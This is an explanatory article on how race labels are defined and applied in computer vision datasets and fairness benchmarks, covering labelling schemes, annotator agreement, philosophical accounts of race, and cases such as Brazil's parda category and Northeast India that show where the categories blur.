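# Racial categories in computer vision: what race labels on images mean and where they fail

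## What race labels on images are and what they are used for

A race label is a racial category, such as Black or East Asian, attached to an image or to the person in it. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from pictures, put such labels mainly on photographs of faces, often to check whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. Every dataset with race labels has a labelling scheme, which is a list of categories and a rule, stated or not, for assigning them. The person who applies the rule is usually an annotator, who is paid or recruited to label images and often has only the picture to go on. The annotator records observed race, the category that someone else, or a model, assigns by looking. This may differ from self-identified race, the category a person chooses for themselves. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer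 Vision* (2024) notes that the people in the pictures seldom supply their own labels.

### Datasets, classifiers and face recognition

*Racial Bias within Face Recognition* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2024) defines a face dataset as three matched lists: the images, an identity label for the person in each image, and a race label for each image. One person may appear many times, so a dataset of 100,000 images may show only 10,000 people. Developers fit a model to one dataset, the training set, and use another, the test set, to measure how well the model does on new faces. A benchmark is a test set that many research groups share, with fixed scoring rules.

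A classifier is a model that takes an image and returns one category from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible, so a race classifier reproduces the annotators' labelling habits. If its only categories are Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, it will assign one of those four to a photograph of a Native American woman.

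Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, distinguish face recognition, which matches an image to a particular individual, from facial classification, which labels a feature of a face, such as perceived gender or ethnicity. Recognition comes in two forms. One-to-one matching, or verification, compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks a face against a stored picture of its owner. One-to-many matching, or identification, compares one image with a gallery of images, as when police search a database for a match to a photograph.

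Kotwal and Marcel (2025) describe the usual steps of face recognition in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*. The system finds the face in each image and aligns it. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents its features, and the system computes how similar two embeddings are. If the similarity score passes a chosen threshold, the system classifies the pair as a match.

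A system can make two kinds of error. A false match, or false positive, occurs when it declares a match between images of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a search through a gallery of 100,000 strangers would produce about ten wrong matches on average. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Kotwal and Marcel cite the case of a Black person whom police in Detroit wrongly arrested after a false match.

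Group fairness is the goal of making a system's error rates or outcomes equal across named groups. A face recognition system that uses a single threshold for everyone can fail to meet this goal, because similarity scores for pairs of different people may run higher in one group than in another. The same threshold might then wrongly match 1 in 10,000 of these pairs in one group and 1 in 1,000 in the other. Calculating either rate requires first deciding which faces belong to which group.

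### Three uses of race labels

Developers use race labels to balance training data because they expect a model trained mostly on White faces to do worse on others. They count the people under each label, then add or remove images until the counts are equal. The results have been mixed. Work from before the deep-learning era, reviewed by Kotwal and Marcel, found that Black people and women benefited when a training set contained more of them, but that balance alone did not remove the gaps in accuracy. A later study found that a training set skewed towards African faces narrowed the gaps more than a balanced one did. Discarding images from the larger groups can also lower overall accuracy. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) scores how strongly each face belongs to each ethnic label, and its experiments show that equal numbers of people per label do not make a dataset balanced.

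Most discussions of fairness focus on using race labels to compare error rates between groups. Two benchmarks remain common for this in 2026, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). RFW has four subsets, one for each ethnic group, with equal numbers of people and images. BFW also balances gender. Researchers run a recognition system on each subset and compare the results. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that RFW's different-person pairs are the ones a system is most likely to confuse within each group, while BFW by default draws its pairs at random. An error rate for "Asian" faces on RFW is therefore not comparable with one on BFW, and the label may also cover different people in the two benchmarks.

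Researchers now make the same kind of comparison for tasks other than recognition. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) adds labels for perceived ethnicity and gender to 16,256 images from an existing face-detection dataset, so that researchers can test whether a detector finds some groups' faces less reliably than others.

Finally, a model can be used to predict race, a practice that European Union law restricts. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts AI-generated pictures of people into White, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino, and the researchers compare the resulting shares with US census data. All three generators tested produced too few images classified as Black. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also uses models to predict race, in a very large collection of captioned web images. To gather examples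 of each category, the researchers searched the captions for related words and had three models label each picture. They kept an image found through the word "India" only if all three models labeled it South Asian.

Studies often use race labels predicted by a classifier to compare error rates between groups. The two main datasets for gaze estimation, the task of working out where a person is looking, had no race labels. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) used a race classifier to add them, and a human annotator then corrected its apparent mistakes and wrote "Unsure" where race was unclear from the picture. Any accuracy gap that such a study finds is therefore between groups assigned by a classifier and checked by one person.

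### The usual schemes and where they come from

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, identify four categories that have become more or less standard in research on fair computer vision: East Asian, South Asian, White and Black. Some datasets use "Indian" for South Asian, "Caucasian" for White or "African" for Black, and "Asian" alone often means East Asian.

The best-known longer list comes from FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 images built to have a balanced mix of racial groups. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), which uses FairFace to test models for bias, lists its seven categories. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) points out that these labels record observed race, since annotators assigned them from the images. Scheuerman and colleagues collected the other lists in the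 table from the databases' own documentation.

| Dataset | Racial categories |
|---|---|
| RFW, BFW | East Asian, South Asian, White, Black (under varying names) |
| FairFace | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino |
| PubFig | White, Asian, Black, Indian |
| 10k US Adult Faces | White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, other |
| RAF-DB | Caucasian, African-American, Asian |
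| Radboud Faces | Caucasian, Moroccan |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Caucasian, Mongoloid, Negroid |

The last row shows the oldest categories. Eighteenth-century European naturalists, including Linnaeus, sorted humanity into a few types, and later anthropologists used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid". *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) follows the scholar Dorothy Roberts in tracing modern racial classification to both the scientific revolution and colonial expansion. Microsoft's documentation for MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity dataset since withdrawn, presented the three terms as covering all the major races of the world. Scheuerman and colleagues found no other database that used all three, although "Caucasian" alone is still in use.

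Race labels on images also derive from government categories. In the United States, officials needed racial categories to administer slavery, citizenship, voting and the census, and they changed the categories as the politics changed. Under the "one-drop rule", a person with any Black ancestry counted as Black, while the 2000 census let people identify with more than one race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) describes American racial categories as constantly contested in politics since the late nineteenth century.

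According to Khan and Fu, the four-group scheme is based partly on the census and partly on how visually distinct its makers thought the groups were. The visual criterion probably explains why the scheme differs from the census. The census counts people of Chinese and Indian origin together as Asian, while the four-group scheme separates them. The census has a separate question about Hispanic origin, whereas FairFace treats Latino as a race alongside White and Black, and the four-group scheme leaves it out.

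### Measuring agreement between annotators

Two annotators with the same list in front of them will not always give a face the same label. The obvious measure is the share of faces on which they agree, but some agreement would occur even if both of them labelled at random. Kappa is a score that takes this part out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 faces into four categories and agree on 74. If each used the four categories equally often and picked blindly, they would agree on about 25. They agreed on 49 more than that, out of a possible 75, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

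The agreement expected by chance depends on the mix of faces. RAF-DB, a dataset of facial expressions, is 77% Caucasian, 15% Asian and 8% African-American. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 62 faces in 100 (0.77² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.622). Annotators who agreed on 74 in 100 would therefore have a kappa of only about 0.31. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two annotators who share a mistaken idea of what a South Asian face looks like will agree very well.

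### How databases and papers explain their categories

Scheuerman and colleagues studied how the makers of image databases define race and assign it to images. They listed the databases mentioned in 277 research papers on face recognition and classification from 2014 to 2019, and read the documentation of the 92 that consisted of images of people. Of these, 34 had no information on race or gender, 25 had only summary figures, such as the percentage of women, and 33 had labels for every image. All 33 had gender labels, and 15 also had race labels.

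Only 6 of those 15 explained how the labelling was done, and only 3 of the 6 also gave a source for their categories. Not all 3 used racial categories, because Scheuerman and colleagues counted skin colour as race information. Two of them, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and IBM's Diversity in Faces, graded skin or measured faces instead. The third, 10k US Adult Faces, took its racial categories from common survey questions and had twelve online workers label each face.

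The makers of MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, did explain how they decided on race labels, and their account shows how much judgement this can involve. The database had 33 people entered under more than one race. In some cases the makers used the race recorded on at least half of the person's images, and in others they looked at the pictures until the team broadly agreed. When they could not guess, as with some people of mixed race, they wrote "Other". The survey covers only documentation, so the other databases may have had equally definite procedures that nobody wrote down, but later users of the labels have no way to find out.

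*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticised researchers for adopting racial categories with little attention to their history or to whether they suit the task. Abdu and colleagues later analysed 60 papers that dealt with race at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness, between 2018 and 2020. Twenty-four named specific categories, using 14 different schemes between them. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, was Black and White or near equivalents. Eight papers used more than two races, with nine different lists between them. No paper used the exact census list, and only 3 of the 24 disclosed how they handled multiracial people: one put them in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other", and one excluded them.

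Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice of racial categories. Some reasons were purely practical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups or the way a city attorney's office had recorded race. Abdu and colleagues accept that variety is not a fault in itself, since different problems call for different groups. Their sample comes from one conference, was coded by a single author, and includes work on court records and Twitter users as well as images, so the exact shares may not hold for computer vision.

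Later reviews do not repeat the count, but none reports that a norm has emerged. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) still finds little attention to justifying the categories. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) writes that fair machine learning generally uses only Black and White as racial categories. Kotwal and Marcel found that face recognition studies used "race" and "ethnicity" interchangeably, and they kept each study's own terms because group names varied so much. The largest recent review, Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), is only indirectly relevant. Of its 189 papers on bias in AI, 57 studied race or ethnicity, often treating them as one thing, and 155 never defined "bias".

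Some newer datasets explain how or why they chose their labels. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, takes its race and colour labels from what politicians declared in official records, and warns that electoral quotas and public funding rules may have affected what they declared. *WIDER-FAIR* labels ethnicity rather than skin tone because lighting can change how skin tone looks in an image. Barack Obama, for example, appears in the dataset twice, with a different skin tone each time.

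## Ancestry, appearance and social category: three meanings of a race label

Most annotators would probably label a photograph of Barack Obama "Black". The label could mean that some of his ancestors lived in Africa, that he has the skin colour and features people associate with African descent, or that American society treats him as a Black man. All three are true of Obama, so it doesn't matter which one the annotator meant. For other people, a label that doesn't specify its meaning can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

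### What would make a label true

Ancestry is where, and among which populations, a person's forebears lived. In this sense, a woman is South Asian if her forebears lived in South Asia, but a usable rule must also specify what share of them lived there and when. Someone with one Indian great-grandparent and seven Irish ones is South Asian if the rule requires only one South Asian forebear, but not if it requires half. The date matters because people move. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer (2019) points out in *How to Be a Biological Racial Realist* that, on the most widely accepted account, everyone now alive descends from a population that lived in East Africa about 100,000 years ago. Under a rule that used that date, everyone would have African ancestry.

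Researchers can measure ancestry by asking people where their parents and grandparents were born, by searching family records, or by comparing a person's DNA with samples from reference populations. These methods can give different results. A family tree has 1,024 places for ancestors ten generations back, and a person carries no DNA from many of those ancestors, so family records may show an ancestor whom a DNA test misses.

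A photograph can make an ancestry label likely but cannot confirm it. In the United States, most people with very dark skin have recent African ancestors. But Melanesians, the indigenous people of New Guinea and nearby Pacific islands, also often have dark skin, very curly hair and full lips, and their ancestors left Africa tens of thousands of years ago.

Appearance, or phenotype, covers observable bodily traits such as skin colour, hair type and the shape of facial features. A label with this meaning is true if the person's traits fall within stated limits, for example skin darker than a given shade on a printed scale. Researchers can match skin against such a scale, measure its colour with an instrument, or measure the proportions of a face. A photograph could be enough to check the label if it shows the relevant traits and the lighting is known.

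Hardly any labelling scheme states limits on appearance. "East Asian" names a region, and an annotator who applies it to a face is judging whether that face resembles faces they associate with the region. Strict limits would give results that few people expect. A Melanesian man whose skin and hair fell within the limits for "Black" would be labelled Black, while a woman with albinism and two Nigerian parents might not be.

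A social category is a group that a society recognises and treats as a race, with consequences for those placed in it. Such a label is true if people and institutions in a particular society, at a particular time, place the person in that group. The label is incomplete if it doesn't specify the society. Researchers can measure a person's social category by asking local people to classify them, asking the person how others treat them, or looking at how schools, courts and employers have classified them.

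A photograph shows only what a stranger would see. If a hundred Americans were shown it and asked the person's race, their answers, rather than the photograph itself, would be good evidence of how Americans classify that face at sight. Those answers would still leave out anything people would learn from the person's surname or accent, or from knowing the person's family.

### Self-identified, observed and recorded race

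Different people may assign different race labels to the same person. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, the sociologist Wendy Roth (2016) lists six things that researchers measure as race: racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry. These are correlated, but two studies that report results "by race" may be comparing different variables, and the choice of variable can change how much inequality a study finds.

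Self-identified race includes two of Roth's dimensions, racial identity and racial self-classification. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, which adapts Roth's list for fairness researchers, defines racial identity as what people say when they answer an open question in their own words, and self-classification as the box they tick on a form. A man who calls himself Lebanese may tick "White" on an American form because it classes people of Middle Eastern origin as White. Spencer reports that between 80% and 97% of Arab Americans chose White on the 2000 census.

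People who tick the same box may mean different things by it. Spencer describes US Census Bureau focus groups on the census race question, in which participants variously defined race as skin colour, ancestry or culture. Many didn't see why Arabs counted as White, and participants recommended that the form define its terms. Asking people for their own race therefore doesn't reveal whether they were answering about ancestry, appearance or social position.

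Observed race depends on the information available to the observer. Someone across the street can judge only by appearance, while a landlord on the telephone may judge by a surname and accent. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* recommends using classification at first sight to study racial profiling, and classification after some interaction to study discrimination in housing or at work. Reflected race is the race people believe others assign to them. Researchers can measure it with a question such as "What race do most people think you are?"

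Annotators who label photographs record observed race based on appearance. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* suggests that for computer vision this is in a sense the same as phenotype, since a system has access only to what is visible. The image does contain only visible traits, but the label is not a record of phenotype. An annotator who writes "Middle Eastern" chooses that category based on expectations about who belongs in it, without measuring anyone's skin or hair.

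Recorded race is the race listed in an official file. It may come from the person, an observer or another file, and these sources can disagree about the same person. Before 1960, interviewers for the US census decided people's race by looking at them. From 1960, people classified themselves, so the same census column changed from observed to self-identified race. In *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race* (2019), the philosopher Sally Haslanger notes that epidemiologists use self-reports, but sometimes also birth certificates, death certificates or a doctor's judgement.

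Race labels in police and court files are often just as unclear. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness concerns risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* reports that the journalist who analysed the county's data said he didn't know how the county had decided each defendant's race. It also reports that a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin said a person's recorded race can change from one record to another within a single jurisdiction. The photograph database MORPH had the same inconsistency for 33 people. Studies have found that people's racial self-identification also changes in response to their arrest records and class position.

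### The Brazilian category parda

Brazil's official category *parda* does not imply any particular ancestry. The word means roughly "brown", though English speakers often translate it as "mixed-race". *UFPR-PEs*, the Brazilian face recognition benchmark of August 2026, keeps the Portuguese word because "mixed-race" presupposes mixed ancestry. People declare the category themselves, based on their looks and how others see them, and two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different categories. In the 2022 census, *parda* was the largest group, at 45.3% of Brazilians, followed by white at 43.5% and black at 10.2%. The indigenous and yellow groups (yellow is the official term for people of East Asian origin) each made up less than 1%.

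*Parda* combines appearance and social category, and people assign it to themselves. If a man declared himself *parda* and a DNA test showed that he had only European ancestry, the test would not make his declaration false. An annotator who labeled his photograph "white" would be recording a separate fact about observed race, not correcting his declaration.

*UFPR-PEs* takes its labels from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, where politicians declare their race or colour when they register as candidates. The benchmark has official portraits of 70,861 people and public videos of 5,103 of them. The researchers extracted 547,519 images of the politicians' faces from 10,811 clips of 30 seconds each. They used software to make a first selection of the faces belonging to each politician, and annotators then reviewed every frame.

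In the main test, a recognition network compared each face from a video with all the portraits and picked the closest. The researchers divided the faces into easy, medium and hard by how similar a network rated each one to the same person's portrait. The recognition network picked the right person for 99.97% of the easy faces, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. The hard faces made up 5% of the total and were often blurred, turned away or partly covered.

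On easy and medium faces, accuracy was close to perfect for every racial group. On hard faces, it was highest for white politicians, followed by black and *parda* politicians, whose results were very similar, and lowest for yellow and indigenous politicians. In another test, where the person in the video might not be among the portraits, accuracy was highest for indigenous politicians and lowest for yellow politicians.

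The order of the groups is weak evidence about race. Indigenous politicians ranked near the bottom in one test and at the top in the other, the researchers tested only one network, and indigenous and yellow Brazilians together make up about 1% of the population. The definition of "hard" also affects the comparison. A face counts as hard because its similarity score is low, and a low score makes a wrong match likely. Comparing groups only within the hard faces leaves out how often each group's faces are hard, which could matter more to the people concerned.

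*UFPR-PEs* argues that self-declared labels are less noisy than labels from annotators or classifiers. Self-declaration avoids disagreement between annotators, but a recognition network receives only an image, and two brothers who look alike may have declared different categories. If the aim is to test whether a system fails more often on people with a certain appearance, self-declared labels measure that appearance only indirectly.

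Incentives can also affect a declaration, which is why the benchmark comes with a warning about electoral quotas and public funding rules. If places or money depend on the category, a candidate who could plausibly declare either white or *parda* has a reason to choose the more advantageous one. The label would still record the declaration accurately, but it would be poorer evidence of how the candidate looks, how voters see them, or what they would have told a census-taker with nothing at stake. Comparing these declarations with ones the same people made without such incentives would show how large the effect is.

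### Philosophical accounts of race

Philosophers have tried to work out which of these meanings, if any, people have in mind when they talk about race. Most of the debate is about current American English, so its conclusions may not hold for Brazil.

**Race as shared ancestry.** Spencer argues that, in one common American usage, races are populations with a shared ancestry. His argument starts with the forms Americans fill in when they apply for a job, a college place or a mortgage. These often list the five races of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the federal government's racial categories: American Indian, Asian, Black, Pacific Islander and White. He thinks people who fill in these forms intend the words to refer to whatever the OMB refers to, much as people who talk about DNA mean whatever biochemists mean by it.

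However, the OMB's own definitions do not pick out the right groups. It defines a Black person as someone with origins in any of the black racial groups of Africa, which includes everyone if one goes back far enough. Limiting the definitions to recent origins would leave many Aboriginal Australians without a race, since none of their recent ancestors lived in any region that the OMB mentions. Others besides Spencer have found fault with the definitions, which Darity and Lefebvre (2024) describe in *Data Collection without Definitions* as a regular target of criticism.

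Spencer proposes that the five names refer directly to five populations that geneticists have identified by clustering DNA samples. A person belongs to each population to the degree that their DNA comes from it, so anyone with any DNA from the African population is Black to that degree. This account covers everyone, including Aboriginal Australians, who count as Pacific Islanders. It also makes every race label a claim about a person's genome, which an annotator can only guess at from a photograph.

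Critics reply that the number of clusters depends on the researcher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* entry explains that a program set to find four clusters returns European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, while one set to find two returns only African and Amerindian groups. Spencer answers that a biological category need not be independent of human interests. The Han of China exist as an ethnic group because of human interests, yet geneticists study them as a real population. For Spencer, it is enough that a category is useful and well supported in a successful science.

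Even if that defends the five populations, it doesn't show that people filling in forms are referring to them. Spencer points out that Hispanic groups with more European ancestry are more likely to report their race as White alone, with a correlation of 0.86 across four national groups. But in the same data, about 53% of Mexican Americans reported White alone, compared with 30% of Dominican Americans, even though their average European ancestry is nearly the same (47% and 50%). A likely reason is that Dominicans have more African ancestry, which American custom has long treated as deciding a person's race.

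Spencer claims only that this is one meaning of "race" among several. Spencer's *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem* argues that all previous theories of race in the United States, including Spencer's own from 2014, were wrong because the correct theory must allow for many meanings. Jackson's *The Perils of Polysemy* welcomes the change but objects that Spencer's account of the official categories still merges three different contexts in which people use them. The account also depends on what the OMB intends at a given time, so a revision of its standard, such as the 2024 revision that the Cato Institute (2026) has criticised, could change what the words refer to.

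**Race as visible traits tied to ancestry and place.** Michael Hardimon's account, which he calls minimalist, defines races as groups of people that differ in their patterns of visible features, whose members share an ancestry peculiar to the group, and that come from a distinctive part of the world. The account's main strength is that it assumes little, with no ranking of groups and no inherited differences in character or intelligence. Hardimon (2012) notes that even the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who denied that biological races exist, accepted that people from different major regions look different.

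The visible pattern describes the group as a whole, so a person may lack the usual features and still belong to the group through ancestry. If Hardimon is right, a photograph is reasonable evidence of race for most people but misleading for some, and doubtful cases depend on the person's ancestry.

The philosopher Joshua Glasgow objects that human appearance varies continuously, without the clumps that separate races would require, and Haslanger agrees. Defenders of biological accounts can reply, using arguments reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that species have no sharp genetic boundaries either and biologists still find them useful. This reply is fair, since groups can differ on average while their members overlap, but it leaves open how many groups there are, which the maker of a labelling scheme has to decide.

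Spencer raises a different objection, using an imaginary case in which all Pacific Islanders except Melanesians have disappeared through intermarriage with Europeans. The remaining Pacific Islanders would look much like Africans. The OMB's scheme would still count the two groups as separate races, but Hardimon's definition could not. Hardimon has dismissed some imaginary cases of this kind as too remote to matter, but Spencer answers that ordinary intermarriage could produce this one.

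Haslanger defines race by **position in a social hierarchy**. A group is a race in a given society if it meets three conditions. First, people observe or imagine that its members have bodily features that count, in that society, as evidence of ancestry from a certain region. Second, the society's prevailing ideas mark people with those features as suited to a position that is in fact privileged or subordinate. Third, this marking contributes to their systematic privilege or subordination. By this definition, Martin Luther King was Black because Americans took his body as a sign of recent African ancestry and this placed him low in the American hierarchy.

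Haslanger's best argument is that social position explains what people most often use race to explain. Gaps between racial groups in education, health and imprisonment have persisted even as belief in inborn racial natures has declined. She attributes them to causes such as segregated housing, schools that depend on local property taxes, and discrimination in hiring. She compares race with slavery, which Aristotle thought was natural for some people. Later generations rejected his view and concluded that slavery was a social position, but they did not deny that there were slaves.

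The philosopher Chike Jeffers objects that if hierarchy defines race, races would cease to exist in an equal society. For Jeffers, being Black is also a matter of shared culture, with its own joys, and would be worth preserving after racism ended. Haslanger replies that her definition leaves open how people should feel about their race, and that a racial identity can be positive even when the position that comes with it is oppressive. Jeffers could accept this and still say that the definition leaves out the shared culture he values. Haslanger also worries about a future in which cultural groups admit members according to looks and descent, but she doesn't claim that hers is the only reasonable definition.

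Her account gives observers a larger role than the others do, because what people see or imagine helps to determine a person's race. An annotator's label does not necessarily match a person's race on this account, because one annotator cannot represent a whole society and may not live in the relevant one. If workers in Nairobi label photographs of Texans, for example, their answers may be poor evidence of how Texans treat one another.

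Some philosophers argue that races do not exist. According to Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack, "race" has always meant a group set apart by its own inherited biology, and the groups people call races don't fit that meaning. Only groups that have married among themselves for many generations come close, such as the Amish and Irish Protestants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, and nobody calls those groups races. Glasgow reached a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Race*, arguing that the ordinary concept requires groups with a distinctive and biologically grounded look, and that no such groups exist.

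If anti-realists are right that races do not exist, the label "Black" on a photograph is false as a statement about the person's race, though it may accurately record the word an annotator chose. Haslanger objects that race could then explain nothing, including the gaps in health and arrests. An anti-realist can reply that beliefs about race, though false, have real effects. Haslanger doubts that false beliefs are enough to explain these gaps, since a poor school that depends on local property taxes stays poor whatever anyone believes about race. Appiah later accepted that racial labels shape people's lives through how others apply them, how people identify with them and how people are treated as a result. Glasgow accepted that society needs something like racial talk, and proposed that people come to think of race as entirely social.

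By this stage the two sides agree on most of the facts, including that society sorts people into groups by looks and supposed descent, and that the sorting does harm. They disagree on whether "race" is an acceptable name for those groups, and some philosophers prefer "racialised group". Glasgow has since adopted a different position, which he calls basic racial realism. It holds that races are large groups in which certain visible traits are unusually common, but are neither biological nor social kinds.

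### Cases that separate the meanings

Suppose two parents of mixed African and European descent have a dark-skinned son with tightly curled hair and a light-skinned daughter with straight hair. The children have the same ancestors, so they must have the same ancestry label, even though they inherit slightly different proportions of African and European DNA. Their appearance labels may differ. Their social category depends on their society's rules. Under the American one-drop rule, neighbours who knew the family would have counted both children as Black, while strangers might have taken the daughter for White. In Brazil, the two could declare different categories without either being wrong. If an annotator labelled their photographs "Black" and "White", the labels would be wrong about ancestry but might be right about appearance.

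A girl born in Korea and adopted as a baby by a White couple in Minnesota is Asian under all three meanings. Her ancestors lived in East Asia, she looks East Asian, and American strangers will treat her as Asian. She may still have no Korean friends, speak only English and think of herself as White. That affects her self-identified race and perhaps her ethnic group, which Haslanger defines by shared culture and distinguishes from race. Asking where her parents come from could give the wrong ancestry, because she might name the country her adoptive parents come from, such as Norway.

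Haslanger discusses a Hmong woman in China or Laos who has no racial identity to report and may never have heard of the category "Asian". Haslanger counts her as Asian in the American sense because Americans would treat her as Asian if she came to the United States. But if a social category must affect a person's actual life, she doesn't belong to this one yet.

A person's racial category can change when they cross a border, even though their DNA and face stay the same. The philosopher Michael Root observed that someone Americans regard as Black would probably not count as Black in Brazil. In parts of Latin America, education and wealth also affect the category, so a person who rises in society may receive a whiter label. Haslanger acknowledges that her definition does not fit Brazil as it stands, and suggests a version in which class and education count alongside bodily features. In Hawaii,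 at least before it became a US state, children of mixed couples were full members of both parents' groups. If a dataset combines labels from several countries, its "Black" faces may come from groups with different membership rules, so an error rate for them would not describe one consistently defined group.

The table applies the three meanings to these people and to the Melanesian man described earlier.

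| Case | Ancestry | Appearance | Social category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned brother and light-skinned sister | Same label | Labels may differ | Same where descent decides; may differ among strangers or in Brazil |
| Korean-born adoptee of White parents in Minnesota | East Asian | East Asian | Asian in the US, even if she identifies as White |
| Hmong woman in Laos who has never heard of "Asian" | Asian | Asian, if she has the usual features | Asian by American rules; perhaps no such category where she lives |
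| Person who moves from Brazil to the US | Unchanged | Unchanged | May change to Black |
| Melanesian man with dark skin and very curly hair | Pacific Islander | May fit "Black" | Pacific Islander on US forms; strangers may treat him as Black |

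## Why the categories have no clear boundary

Annotators usually decide whether a person is "South Asian" by looking at a face, even though the label seems to describe where the person's ancestors lived. Khan and Fu argue that this leaves the usual categories without a clear boundary. They describe four problems: the categories are badly defined, they produce strange groupings when taken literally, they hide the differences between ethnic groups, and many people fit none of them.

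### The argument step by step

The reasoning about boundaries has six steps:

1. To sort people into a category, an annotator needs a rule for who belongs.
2. Most datasets state no rule, but the category names allude to regions of the world. The obvious rule is that people belong if their origins lie in the region.
3. Politics determined where many of the borders run, and people who live near a border tend to look like their neighbours on the other side.
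4. A region can also contain people who look typical of another category.
5. A literal reading therefore puts some people in a category where hardly anyone would place them at sight.
6. The labels must then refer to origin and looks together, but the usual schemes have no rule for combining the two.

The claim that the names allude to regions is the easiest to dispute, since "Black" and "White" are colour words, although some datasets use "African" and "Caucasian", which refer to places. If a dataset maker defined "Black" purely by skin colour and facial features, the argument would not apply to that category. But defining a category strictly by appearance also gives odd results, as the case of the Melanesian man showed.

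A rule that assigns racial categories by a border can be exact even if the border is arbitrary and separates cousins. Annotators have trouble applying such a rule because they have only a photograph, which doesn't show which side of the border someone's family comes from.

A dataset maker could still set a precise rule, such as counting people as South Asian if at least three of their grandparents came from a listed set of countries. That rule would settle nearly every case, but no annotator could apply it to a picture of a stranger.

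### South Asia and Northeast India

Several datasets have a category called "Indian". If the word means the country, the category depends on how Britain divided its Indian empire in 1947. A Punjabi family in Amritsar would belong to it, while a Punjabi family in Lahore, about 50 kilometres away in Pakistan, would not. Khan and Fu call this obviously arbitrary and suggest that "Indian" more reasonably means the whole subcontinent.

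The wider region includes Lahore but has a longer outer border, with Iran and Afghanistan to the west, China to the north and Myanmar to the east. Some peoples live on both sides of these borders too, such as the Baloch in Pakistan and Iran and the Naga in India and Myanmar. Widening the region again would only move the problem to new borders.

The eastern edge of South Asia causes the most trouble, because many people in Northeast India have features that are more common in East Asia. A Naga woman whose family has always lived in the Indian state of Nagaland is South Asian by origin, but an annotator who saw only her photograph would probably label her East Asian. Most people would find that label natural, although it is a mistake if the categories are read literally as referring to origin.

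Redrawing the region to leave out the Northeast would make her label fit her looks, but only because the new boundary was based on people's faces, so the label would no longer depend on origin alone. Redrawing would also fail in Assam, the most populous north-eastern state, where people who look typically South Asian and people who look typically East Asian live in the same towns.

Researchers can leave such cases out. In *Are you from North or South India?*, Katti and Arun (2017) tested whether people can tell northern from southern Indian faces. They defined the two regions to exclude states with a distinctive or ambiguous identity, including Assam, West Bengal and Kerala. This is reasonable in a study of how people recognise faces, but a dataset meant to represent South Asians can't so easily leave out Assam's more than 30 million people.

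Even where the label is not in doubt, it covers hundreds of ethnic groups with their own languages and cultures. Khan and Fu point out that a fairness test using only racial categories cannot measure bias against any one of these groups. They add that a system could harm someone from a disadvantaged group by treating that person as a member of a privileged one.

### Datasets that mix origin and looks

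*Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) used both kinds of evidence to build the dataset Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild (LAOFIW). It combined 43 terms for national origin, such as "German" and "Polish", with words such as "man" and "girl" in an image search engine. After duplicates were removed, the remaining 14,000 pictures were sorted by hand into four "ancestral origins", chosen because they were visually distinct: sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian Subcontinent, Europe and East Asia.

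The search term was evidence of origin, but a person sorting the pictures chose the final label. If a search for Indian women had returned the Naga woman's photograph, the term would have suggested the Indian Subcontinent, while her face would have suggested East Asia. The sorter would have had to choose between them, and calling the result "ancestral origin" hides that choice.

One of the oddest published categories is in DiveFace, a dataset of more than 120,000 images of 24,000 people. In *SensitiveNets* (2019), Morales, Fierrez and colleagues divided these people into three groups by ancestral origin. The first group has origins in Japan, China, Korea and nearby countries, the second in Europe and the Americas, and the third in "Sub-Saharan Africa, India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, among others". *SensitiveLoss* (2020) later named the third group "African/Indian".

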